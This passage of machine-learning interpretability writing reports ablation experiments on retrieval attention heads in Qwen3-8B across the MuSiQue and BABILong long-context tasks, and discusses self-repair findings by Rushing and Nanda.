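The retrieval heads from Qwen3-8B transferred better to other tasks. Disabling the top 50 lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking people and objects through a long story. Disabling random heads changed either score by at most 0.05. This is good evidence that the heads have a role in retrieval across several tasks, but in all of these tasks the model answers a question from a long text.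 Only a measurement on ordinary text could show how much the heads contribute when there is no question to answer.

Rushing and Nanda compared direct effects with ablation on ordinary text. Self-repair varied so much from token to token that the two measures can differ greatly on a particular sentence, even for a head where they agree on average.
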